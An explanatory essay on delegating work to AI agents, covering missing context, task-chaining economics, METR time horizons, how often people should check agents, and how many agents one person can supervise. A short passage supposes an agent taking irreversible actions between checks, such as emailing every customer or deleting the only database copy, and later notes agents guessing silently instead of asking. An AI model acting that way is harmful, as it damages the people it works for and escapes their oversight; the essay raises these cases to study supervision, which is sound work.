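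According to Anthropic, Claude can restructure part of a program because the code is usually in one place, whereas a sales strategy for an important customer may depend on company records and on what account managers, marketers and outside contacts know but have never written down.

The examples are persuasive, but the 0.38 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It describes differences between kinds of task, and some kinds, such as summarising a report, naturally have long inputs and short outputs. It also covers only work that companies did delegate. To show that missing context stops companies from delegating, we would need to know what work they tried or wanted to delegate but could not.

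More recent evidence is suggestive at best. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Firms might reorganise to bring scattered knowledge together, but they could have many other reasons.

### Will better models infer what is missing?

One could reply that a good enough model will work out what people leave unsaid, as an experienced colleague does. It also won't have to infer everything, because people don't care about most of the details they leave out. If the developer has no opinion on the colour of the download button, any sensible colour will do.

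Anthropic (2026) found some support for this in the June edition of its Economic Index. When people produced a blog post in Claude's chat or office-work products, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Many people apparently let the agent make most of the choices. (The comparison doesn't show whether they liked the posts as much, or whether their files already contained the guidance they would otherwise have typed.)

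The reply is strongest for facts that the agent can look up. A better model should be better at searching the code, finding the right policy and noticing that the school pays every term. But search can't yet fully replace a good brief. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tests agents that must answer customers using a large collection of documents. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 39.7 when given the right documents and 24.7 when it had to find them itself. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, and nothing in principle prevents them from closing it.

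An agent can't look up facts that exist only in someone's memory. A model could guess from the payment history that the owner had made an arrangement with the school, but it could not know what they had agreed. Sometimes there is no sign that anything is missing. If a person wants a list of users aged 18 to 34 but writes "find me all users", the request looks complete, and an agent that follows it perfectly will return the wrong list. Pu and colleagues excluded cases like this from their tests because the agent had successfully completed a different task. Such cases still occur in real work, so their results may understate this part of the problem.

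Preferences are harder still, although a model can often predict them from a person's past choices. An agent that has seen the developer reject three new libraries can guess that they will reject a fourth. Prediction works less well for a new user or an unusual decision. As the previous section described, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in many of those cases the answer may not have been in any file.

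Sometimes there is no preference to infer yet. *The Construction of Preference* (2006), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's collection of decades of research, indicates that people often form preferences while choosing, instead of looking up ones they already have. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect subjective work, such as designing a logo, to need repeated feedback from a person. A better model can produce more useful drafts, which may shorten the process, but the person still has to look at them and decide. The shop owner, too, may have no view on whether a charity deserves the same patience as the school until a charity falls 60 days behind.

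## Why can handing over a longer sequence of steps save human time?

A brief never holds everything, so people have to check what an agent returns, but not necessarily every step. If the result of five steps takes about as long to check as the result of one, handing over all five together saves most of the checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built an economic model around this idea in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They assume that verification time does not grow with the size of the task, whereas in Liang's model, described earlier, it grows in proportion. How much time longer runs save depends largely on which assumption is closer to the truth.

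### Manual, augmented and automated steps

In the model, work is a fixed sequence of steps, and the result is worth nothing until every step is complete. The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings.

In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the output to another AI step without a person checking it. An AI chain is a sequence of AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. The data scientist could have AI fetch the data, build the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the report. Fetching and analysis would be automated, and drafting would be augmented. Each attempt at the chain is a single run.

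AI sometimes fails, and then the person has it try again. If an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, it takes $1/q$ attempts on average to get a good result. If the person spends $t$ minutes prompting and checking each time, the step takes $t/q$ minutes of human time on average. A chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. Demirer and colleagues assume that failures are independent, so the probability of success for a chain that runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$ is the product of the steps' probabilities, and

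$$\text{expected human time} = \frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \cdots \times q_r}$$

where $t_r$ is the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last step once. Adding an earlier step to the chain leaves $t_r$ unchanged but makes success less likely, so the person pays for the extra step only through additional attempts.

### Why a person might hand over a step they do more cheaply

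The paper's main example has three unnamed steps. Suppose the shop owner from earlier wants a one-page summary of the year's costs. The three steps are then copying the figures from a pile of supplier invoices, assigning each cost to a product line, and writing the summary. The numbers below come from the paper, and we treat them as minutes.

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking one attempt | AI's success rate | Expected time if AI does only this step |
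|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the figures | 25 | 25 | 95% | 25/0.95 = 26.3 |
| Assign the costs | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 3.5/0.3 = 11.7 |
| Write the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4/0.9 = 4.4 |

Taken one at a time, the owner should copy the figures and assign the costs by hand and leave the summary to AI. This takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the owner checks only the summary, the expected time is

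$$\frac{4}{0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{4}{0.2565} = 15.6 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 3.9 attempts at four minutes each. The owner saves nearly 20 minutes by handing over a step that AI gets wrong 70% of the time and that the owner could do in six minutes.

Most of the saving comes from handing over the copying, but the copying can't join the chain unless the step between it and the summary does too. Adding that middle step to the summary raises the expected time by 10.4 minutes, to 4/(0.3 × 0.9) = 14.8, and spares the owner only six minutes of work, a net loss of 4.4 minutes. Adding the copying raises the expected time by another 0.8 minutes, to 15.6, and spares the owner 25 minutes of work, a net gain of 24.2. Together, the two additions save just under 20 minutes compared with handing over the summary alone.

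Demirer and colleagues prove that, in general, however large a person's advantage on a step, there are some neighbouring steps that would make it take less human time to hand the step over. They also prove that making any of the three steps more reliable never moves the middle step back to the person. If AI assigned costs correctly more than about 43% of the time, chaining that step with the summary would be worthwhile even if the owner still copied the figures.

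### Why the order of steps matters

A chain can only contain consecutive steps, so two jobs with the same steps in different orders can gain different amounts from AI. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two hard steps and two easier ones. Each hard step, like assigning the costs above, takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 minutes per AI attempt, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. Each easier step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes per attempt, and AI succeeds 70% of the time.

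An easy step alone takes 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, slightly more than the 8 minutes it takes by hand. Chaining doesn't help if easy and hard steps alternate. An easy step followed by a hard one would take 3.5/(0.7 × 0.3) = 16.7 minutes as a chain, compared with 14 by hand, and a chain in the reverse order would take 28.6 minutes. The person therefore does all four steps by hand, which takes 8 + 6 + 8 + 6 = 28 minutes.

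If the two easier steps come one after the other, a chain of both takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16. The hard steps still take 12 minutes by hand, so the total falls from 28 minutes to 24.2, and changing only the order of the steps saves about 13%.

People often can't choose the order of the steps, since nobody can summarise an analysis before doing it. The example is better read as a comparison between two jobs. In an interview for Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Peyman Shahidi, one of the model's creators, contrasts teaching with tutoring. A teacher prepares material in advance, and AI can do several parts of that in a row. A tutor does similar things in constant exchange with a student, which leaves few uninterrupted sequences of steps to hand over. Where the order is flexible, a person could first do the steps that need their own judgement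 and then hand over the rest together.

Demirer and colleagues measure how scattered the suitable steps are with a fragmentation index. Imagine a manager who could foresee which steps AI would get right at the first attempt, and who made a chain of each unbroken stretch of successes. The index is the expected human time under that plan. If every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand, the order of the steps affects the index only through the term

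$$-(q_1q_2 + q_2q_3 + \cdots + q_{m-1}q_m)$$

where $m$ is the number of steps. With the success rates from the four-step example, the sum in brackets is 0.63 when easy and hard steps alternate and 0.79 when the easy steps come first, so grouping them lowers the index by 0.16 of a check. The index is only a rough guide to the best achievable time. Under these conditions, it can be anywhere from a quarter of that time to five quarters of it.

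### Why gains can arrive in jumps

AI can improve gradually for a long time with little effect before another small improvement suddenly matters a lot. Demirer and colleagues show this with the last two steps of the invoice example. They give AI a general quality between 0 and 1, and assume that its success rate on the summary equals that quality. For the harder step of assigning costs, the success rate is that quality raised to the eleventh power.

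| AI quality | Success at assigning costs | Success at the summary | Cheapest arrangement | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | almost 0% | 40% | Both by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.70 | 2% | 70% | AI writes the summary | 11.7 |
| 0.90 | 31% | 90% | AI writes the summary | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | 95% | Chain of both | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | Chain of both | 4.0 |

The best arrangement changes at a quality of 0.5 and again at about 0.92. Just below 0.92, raising quality by 0.01 saves around three seconds. Just above it, the same improvement saves about 80 seconds, because it now makes two steps more reliable and the harder one improves quickly. (The expected time doesn't drop at the threshold itself, since the old and new arrangements take equally long there. What jumps is the payoff from further improvement.)

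The paper connects this to the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which brought modest gains until companies reorganised production around them. Shahidi told Burnham that adopting AI costs a company more than it gains until it reaches the threshold. His claim goes beyond the example, in which a company that gains nothing from AI doesn't use it, but real companies do pay for software and training before they see results. A large company's total output could still rise smoothly, because its many kinds of work would reach their thresholds at different times.

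Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, offers another reason for uneven gains. Doing one task can make a worker better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in a closely related group then adds little, because workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the tasks machines cannot do. Automating the rest of the group adds more. If this is right, an owner who stops handling invoices altogether might also get worse at spotting errors in the summary.

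### What the data can establish

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions using two datasets. The first was O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, from which they used 872 occupations. The second was Anthropic's data on millions of conversations with Claude, which they used to see which tasks people do with AI. O\*NET does not give the order of the tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

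Their other source was a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had listed the steps in order. It covered 525 groups of processes but had no information about AI use, so the researchers matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. Only 15% of steps had a close enough match, and the researchers counted the rest as not done with AI.

| Prediction | Occupations, ordered by a language model | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
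|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI sit next to each other | Stretches average 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Stretches average 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orders |
| AI use is more likely next to another step done with AI | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely, after controls for occupation or type of activity | Too few cases to test |
| AI use is lower where suitable steps are scattered | No clear effect | Lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fragmentation |

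GPT-5-mini may have put tasks together because they sound alike, which would create stretches of AI use that don't exist in real work. To test the method, the researchers shuffled the steps of 345 short business processes and had the model restore the order. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and recovered the full order in 24% of cases. On records of eight real processes, including traffic fines and hospital sepsis care, it put 79% of all pairs in the right order. Ten other prompts gave similar results. The model's orders are clearly better than guesses, but they contain many mistakes.

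The business processes avoid this problem because practitioners wrote down the order, but matching their steps to O\*NET tasks introduces another. Neighbouring steps often have similar wording, so they may match similar tasks and receive the same AI label. That alone could produce stretches slightly longer than expected by chance. The fragmentation effect was negative at every cut-off the researchers tried for how close a match had to be, but its size varied from 0.11 to 0.63.

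A more basic limitation is that the Claude data show which kinds of tasks people used Claude for, but not whether it did several tasks in a row without a person checking its work. Two neighbouring tasks could come from separate conversations, with a person reading the output of each. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. They also did not measure human time, so their evidence fits the model but does not test whether chains save time.

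### How much depends on the final check

The invoice example saves time mainly because nobody checks the copied figures separately, which would take 25 minutes. Instead, a four-minute check of the summary at the end of the chain has to catch errors in both the figures and the assignment of costs. This is realistic for some software, where a quick test can show whether the whole program works, but much less so for a summary of invoices, where a mistyped number may leave no visible trace.

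If the owner had to check all three outputs in full on every attempt, each attempt would take 32.5 minutes and the chain about 127. Demirer and colleagues argue that checks could take longer for longer chains without changing their argument, provided that each added step lengthens the check by less time than the step would take on its own. They are right about the direction, but this limit is too generous if the person spends the extra time on every attempt. With even 20 extra seconds per earlier step, ending the chain after assigning the costs and having AI write the summary separately takes slightly less time than the full chain. Above about 5.3 extra minutes per earlier step, no chain beats the original 35.4 minutes, even though copying the figures alone would take 25 minutes.

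The model also assumes that the person catches every failure. Careless checking always shortens the time to acceptance, which makes the chain look more efficient. Suppose the owner notices every fault in the writing but only nine in ten faults from the earlier steps. The owner then accepts a summary after 12.5 minutes on average instead of 15.6, but one in five accepted summaries is wrong. The chain is still worthwhile if a wrong summary does less than about 115 minutes' worth of harm, which may be true of an internal note but is unlikely for a tax return.

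Failures may not be independent either. Retrying helps when the AI was unlucky, but not when it lacks a fact that only the owner knows. Suppose the 30% success rate means that the AI can always assign the costs in three out of ten piles of invoices and never in the other seven. The best plan is then to try the chain once and go back to working step by step if it fails. This takes 4 + 0.74 × 35.4 = 30.4 minutes on average, which reduces the saving from nearly 20 minutes to five.

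The formula could also be too pessimistic. If the same attempts tend to fail at several steps, the whole chain has a higher success rate than the product of the steps' success rates. A person who finds a fault can explain it, which should improve the next attempt, whereas the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success.

In the model, retries use only human attention. Demirer and colleagues justify this by noting that another attempt costs nothing extra under a subscription, and argue that the same forces would apply if each attempt carried a charge. But retries also bring the person back more often. Using the earlier guess of five minutes lost at each return, 3.9 attempts add about 19.5 minutes to the chain, for a total of 35.1 minutes. The step-by-step arrangement needs only 1.1 attempts on average, all at the summary, and its total rises to 41 minutes. The chain still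 saves time, but only six minutes instead of 20. It also takes longer to finish if each attempt runs for half an hour.

These calculations suggest that where a chain ends may matter more than how long it is. A good endpoint is quick to check and shows whether the earlier steps went well. The same quantities affect the best interval between checks, and when many chains finish at the same time, verification becomes the scarce resource. Demirer and colleagues expect handoffs between human workers to take little effort after a finished design or an approved specification, and a lot of effort in the middle of something. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* also includes reconstructing what someone else has done in the extra work created by splitting tasks between people. A person who takes over from an agent halfway through probably has to do the same reconstruction.

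### O-ring models of automation

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes how one bad step can ruin a whole product. In his model, the qualities of the steps multiply, so a weak step lowers the value of all the others. David Autor, another economist, later argued in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

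*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides fixed hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Alex Imas's newsletter article *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the model, in which the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks. If a machine takes over one, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, and their combined quality, multiplied together, rises by a factor of (4/3)³ = 2.37. Total output therefore rises as long as the machine does its task more than about 42% as well as the worker did (1/2.37).

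For different reasons, both models predict that it will sometimes be best for companies to automate several tasks together, and that steady improvements in AI can suddenly change how people work. In the chain model, a company saves checks by handing over neighbouring steps, so the saving depends on their order. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the result comes from how workers redistribute their time, regardless of task order. Their worker also uses the freed time to improve the product, whereas Demirer and colleagues count that time as saved.

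The models also treat errors differently. In the chain model, the person repeats the work until it is right, so a low success rate adds time but doesn't reduce quality. In an O-ring model, poor work stays in the product. If we loosely treat the 30% success rate for assigning costs as 30% of the owner's quality, giving AI that step would free enough time to raise the combined quality of the other two by a factor of (3/2)² = 2.25. Output would still fall by about a third, because 0.3 × 2.25 = 0.675. So handing over the step that AI usually gets wrong makes sense only if the owner can recognise a bad result at the end.

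## How often should a person check, and how many agents can one person supervise?

Checking only at the end of a chain of steps works well when an attempt is short and easy to repeat. When an agent works for hours, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so a late check puts more work at risk. The increase depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

### The half-life model

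Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need to do the work. The chance of success then halves over each stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive material decays. For a task of length $t$ and an agent with half-life $h$,

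$$\text{chance of success} = 2^{-t/h}$$

The half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 8 hours completes a 2-hour task 84% of the time, an 8-hour task 50% of the time and a 16-hour task 25% of the time. Its success rate is at least 80% only on tasks of up to about 2.6 hours, and at least 99% only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes.

The reasoning resembles that of the AI chain, in which every step has to succeed, but Ord counts time instead of steps, so a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of getting through two days' work. A constant failure rate would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes, since an agent that noticed and repaired them would not fail so predictably.

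### METR's time horizons

METR supplied the data for this model. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, times them, and has each AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. It then fits a curve of each agent's success rate against human time and finds the agent's horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The best AI model in Ord's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

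Horizons have since grown so long that METR has had trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model. METR later warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week here means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant error rate would put the 80% horizon at about 13 hours and the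 99% horizon at 35 minutes.

The exact time horizons are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

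METR also measured the horizons on unusually tidy tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. The November update also included some work that needs judgement, and models did worse on it. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

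*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam extrapolates METR's data to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal research tasks, which would be about 12 minutes.

I would not conclude from this that agents need a check every 12 minutes, because a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 8 hours on tasks it can do, but 15% of its tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which reduces its 80% horizon from 2.6 hours to 42 minutes. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to less than 9 minutes. Shorter runs would not help the agent complete those tasks, although an early check might reveal that they are impossible.

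### Is the error rate constant?

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's idea of a constant error rate by fitting a Weibull curve, which lets the rate change as the task goes on. The chance of success is $2^{-(t/h)^k}$. If $k$ is 1, the error rate is constant. If $k$ is below 1, errors become rarer with time, and if it is above 1, they become more common. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate, as Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

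The choice of curve matters most when work must be very reliable. The table compares three curves that all give an agent a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task. For METR's type of curve, we set the slope so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | Success on 2-hour task | Success on 16-hour task | 80% success up to | 99% success up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
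| Constant rate | 84% | 25% | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weibull with $k$ = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds |
| METR's type of curve | 80% | 33% | 2.0 hours | 5 minutes |

Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, so we have little idea which of the 99% figures is closest to the truth. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

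As tasks get longer, the success rate in OpenAI's October figures also falls more slowly than it would at a constant failure rate. At a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 46% unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply about 21% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The actual figure was 35%.

None of this shows that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 2 hours on half of its tasks and 32 hours on the other half, with an error rate that stays constant during each task. It would succeed at 73% of 2-hour tasks and 45% of 8-hour tasks. If the error rate were the same for all tasks, success would fall from 73% to 28%. Most of the early failures are on hard tasks, and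 most of the successes at longer lengths are on easy ones.

There is good evidence of such a mixture. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but according to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. At a constant error rate per human minute, the longer task would have 15 times as many errors on average if the first error didn't end it.

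Errors may even become more common as a task gets longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when they began a 48-step task. Most of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model also did worse when the task was longer. When Zhao instead gave Qwen the correct halfway result and set the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of the short task.

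These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so we can learn little about agents in real work from the size of the effect. But the result suggests that a check can do more than catch mistakes, since confirming a halfway result lets the agent start again on a shorter problem. Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that error rates fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise for the strongest models in the older dataset. The evidence for a rise assumes that the early steps of long tasks are no harder than those of short ones, and that assumption failed in the arithmetic experiment. For now, a constant rate seems a reasonable starting point for choosing how often to check, as long as nobody relies on it for 99% reliability.

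### An illustrative checking interval

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the best interval between checks depends on, but it is not a tested rule. Suppose a person checks an agent after every $T$ hours of its work. Each check takes a fixed $c$ hours of the person's time, at a wage of $w$ an hour, and an hour of the agent's work costs $a$. The agent makes an error every $M$ hours on average. The person finds any error at the next check and must throw away all the work from that interval.

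Checking costs $cw/T$ for each hour of agent work. If $T$ is much shorter than $M$, an interval contains an error with a probability of about $T/M$, and the error wastes work worth $aT$. Spread over the $T$ hours of the interval, the expected loss is $aT/M$ an hour. The total cost per hour is therefore

$$\frac{cw}{T} + \frac{aT}{M}$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, $-cw/T^2 + a/M$, is zero, which gives

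$$T = \sqrt{\frac{cwM}{a}}$$

If a check takes 6 minutes ($c$ = 0.1), errors come every 10 hours and an agent-hour costs as much as a human hour, the best interval is 1 hour. If an agent-hour costs a quarter as much, wasted work matters less and the best interval is 2 hours. (Counting the extra checks on repeated work shortens these to about 57 minutes and 1 hour 49 minutes.)

The best interval grows with the square root of the time between errors, so errors have to become four times rarer before it doubles. If horizons double every 3.6 months and nothing else changes, the best interval doubles only about every 7 months. The interval doesn't need to be exact, because checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the combined loss from checks and errors by only 25%.

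The formula uses hours of agent running time, whereas METR's horizons use the time a person would need for the same work. At a constant error rate, a half-life of 8 human hours means an error every 11.5 human hours on average. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, it makes an error every 2.9 hours of running time on average. With a 6-minute check and equal hourly costs, the best interval between checks would be about 32 minutes.

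Computer engineers have solved nearly the same problem. A program that runs for days can save its state at intervals, so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save. In 1974, John Young showed that the best interval is approximately $\sqrt{2cM}$, where $c$ is the time a save takes and $M$ is the average time between crashes. With the numbers above, that is about 1.4 hours. The extra 2 appears because a crash stops the program at once and wastes half an interval on average, while an agent that has made a mistake may carry on until the next check and waste the whole interval. Young's longer interval would apply to agents too if automatic tests stopped them as soon as they went wrong, or if the person could keep everything done before the mistake.

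The agent's error rate may change over time, but this affects the best checking interval less than one might expect. Suppose each check resets the error rate, and the chance of an error in the first hour stays at 10%. The best interval is 1 hour if the error rate is constant, about 1.4 hours if errors become rarer over time ($k$ = 0.6), and 51 minutes if they become more common ($k$ = 1.5).

### Why only the fixed part of a check favours longer runs

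So far, a check takes 6 minutes whether the agent has worked for ten minutes or ten hours. Real review usually takes longer when there is more to read. Suppose each hour of agent work also needs $v$ hours of reading. A check then takes $c + vT$ hours, and the human cost per hour of agent work is

$$\frac{(c + vT)w}{T} = \frac{cw}{T} + vw$$

The new term, $vw$, doesn't contain $T$, so the best interval stays the same. The person has the same amount to read however often they check. Longer runs save time only on the fixed part of each check, such as remembering the task, opening the right files and setting up a test. If the person also has to read the replacement for discarded work, each loss takes up more of their time, so the best interval becomes slightly shorter.

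This can make the benefit of longer runs small. With 6 fixed minutes per check and 15 minutes of reading per agent-hour, hourly checks take 21 minutes of a person's time per agent-hour. Checking every two hours takes 18 minutes per agent-hour, a saving of only 14%. Most real checks probably fall between the fixed check of the AI chain model and Liang's proportional one, so measuring how much of a review is fixed would be useful before making runs longer.

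### Irreversible actions and missed errors

The formula assumes that a mistake can waste only the work done since the last check. This is false if the agent emails every customer or deletes the only copy of a database. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can still act between checks. A person has to check before any such action, however well the rest of the run is going. Other mistakes, such as a wrong price on a live website, get worse until someone notices them, so they call for shorter intervals than the formula gives.

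Missed errors can also shorten the best interval between checks. Suppose a person catches each error only half the time, and has to discard all the work built on a missed error when they find it. An error then wastes two intervals on average instead of one, and the best interval falls from 1 hour to about 42 minutes. This assumes that each check gives the person a new chance to notice the error. A reviewer who doesn't know that a school has a special arrangement will miss the same mistake every time, so more checks will only add work. People may also check less carefully when they check often.

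### How many agents can one person supervise?

Someone who checks an agent for a few minutes every hour could use the rest of the hour to supervise others. Researchers who study how people control robots call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again:

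$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

If agents run for 45 minutes and need 5 minutes of attention each, one person can supervise ten, because they can attend to nine others while the first runs. If agents run for 45 seconds and need 45 seconds of attention, one person can supervise two.

The second case matches the median run in Claude Code, whereas 45-minute runs are very rare. People who want to supervise ten agents therefore need to choose different tasks or brief the agents differently. The neglect time can also be shorter than the run. An agent that misunderstands the task after five minutes and continues for another 40 has worked acceptably for only five minutes.

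Reading time limits fan-out just as it limits the benefit of longer runs. If each check takes a fixed 6 minutes and there is no other reading, one-hour runs allow a fan-out of 11. If each hour of agent work also requires 15 minutes of reading, the fan-out falls to 3.9. Two-hour runs raise it only to 4.3, and at this reading rate it can never exceed 5.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* replaces neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot stays active after an instruction. It also uses the equation in reverse to calculate how much effort each robot requires. This is useful because attention is hard to time directly. If agents run unattended for 45 minutes and a developer can keep only four going, each run probably takes about 15 minutes of attention, even if the developer spends only two of them typing.

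### What waiting does to the estimate

The basic formula assumes that each agent finishes just as the person becomes free. In practice, two agents may finish at once, and one has to wait. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise the formula for assuming ideal conditions and ignoring false alarms.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula in 2008, in work on controlling several unmanned aircraft. They added waiting time to interaction time:

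$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

An aircraft that needs help may wait because the operator hasn't noticed, is busy with another aircraft, or is still working out what is happening. In simulations, counting these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the main cause. Even in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%. Adding 5 minutes of waiting to the ten-agent example reduces the fan-out from 10 to 5.5.

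That correction may be too strict for many AI agents, because a coding agent that waits too long usually just loses time, while an aircraft can crash. Suppose the person keeps all ten agents, and that run lengths and attention times vary randomly around averages of 45 and 5 minutes. In a standard queueing calculation with exponentially distributed times, each finished agent waits about 10 minutes for the person, who is busy 83% of the time. About 7.5 agents are running at any moment, instead of the nine that would run with perfect timing. Output is therefore about a sixth lower, which may be acceptable if agents are cheap and nothing is urgent.

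Both versions of the formula leave out a lot, including the fatigue of supervising many agents. Crandall and Cummings (2007) limit their analysis of robot teams to identical robots doing independent tasks, but two coding agents may edit the same file, so a decision about one affects the other.

The evidence from AI agents is only indirect. OpenAI's average researcher used 5.7 workdays of agent time each day, or about 46 agent-hours. A researcher who works eight hours can therefore give each agent-hour at most 10.5 minutes of attention. This would be consistent with a fan-out of six or seven, but some agents probably run overnight, and others may report to another agent instead of the researcher. A proper test of the formula would have to give people different numbers of agents and find out when adding another stops increasing the amount of accepted work.

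### When questions limit the number of workers

Economists have studied the same limit in human organisations. In a 2000 paper, Luis Garicano described a firm as a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest to an expert. The expert has to spend time on every question, including those they can't answer, so the expert's time limits how many workers the firm can use.

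Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and asks an expert about the 20% they can't solve, and the expert needs 15 minutes for each question. Each worker then takes up an average of 3 minutes of the expert's time per hour, so the expert can help 20 workers. If the workers learn enough to ask half as often, or if each answer takes half as long, the expert can help 40.

Fan-out treats the time each robot needs as given, but in Garicano's model the firm can change that time by deciding how much workers should learn. Teaching them is expensive, so it makes sense to teach what comes up often and leave rare problems to the expert. If asking questions becomes easier, workers should learn less and ask more. In the shop, a tax rule that every report needs would be worth writing down, but an arrangement with one customer that comes up once a year might not be.

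Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extended this model to AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They compare AI agents that can work on their own with agents that can only help people. AI that can work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, partly because it gives them more workers to help. The least knowledgeable people are the main beneficiaries when AI can only help, because they get answers they would otherwise lack. Total output is higher when AI can work on its own. These results are theoretical and depend on agents passing on the problems they cannot solve.

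That is a demanding assumption for today's agents. The agent that built the download button, for example, didn't ask about tax, whereas a worker in Garicano's model always asks when they don't know the answer. If agents don't recognise what they don't know, they will ask few questions, and one expert will appear able to supervise many of them. But the expert will have to find the wrong guesses during review, so counting only questions would overestimate how many agents one person can supervise.

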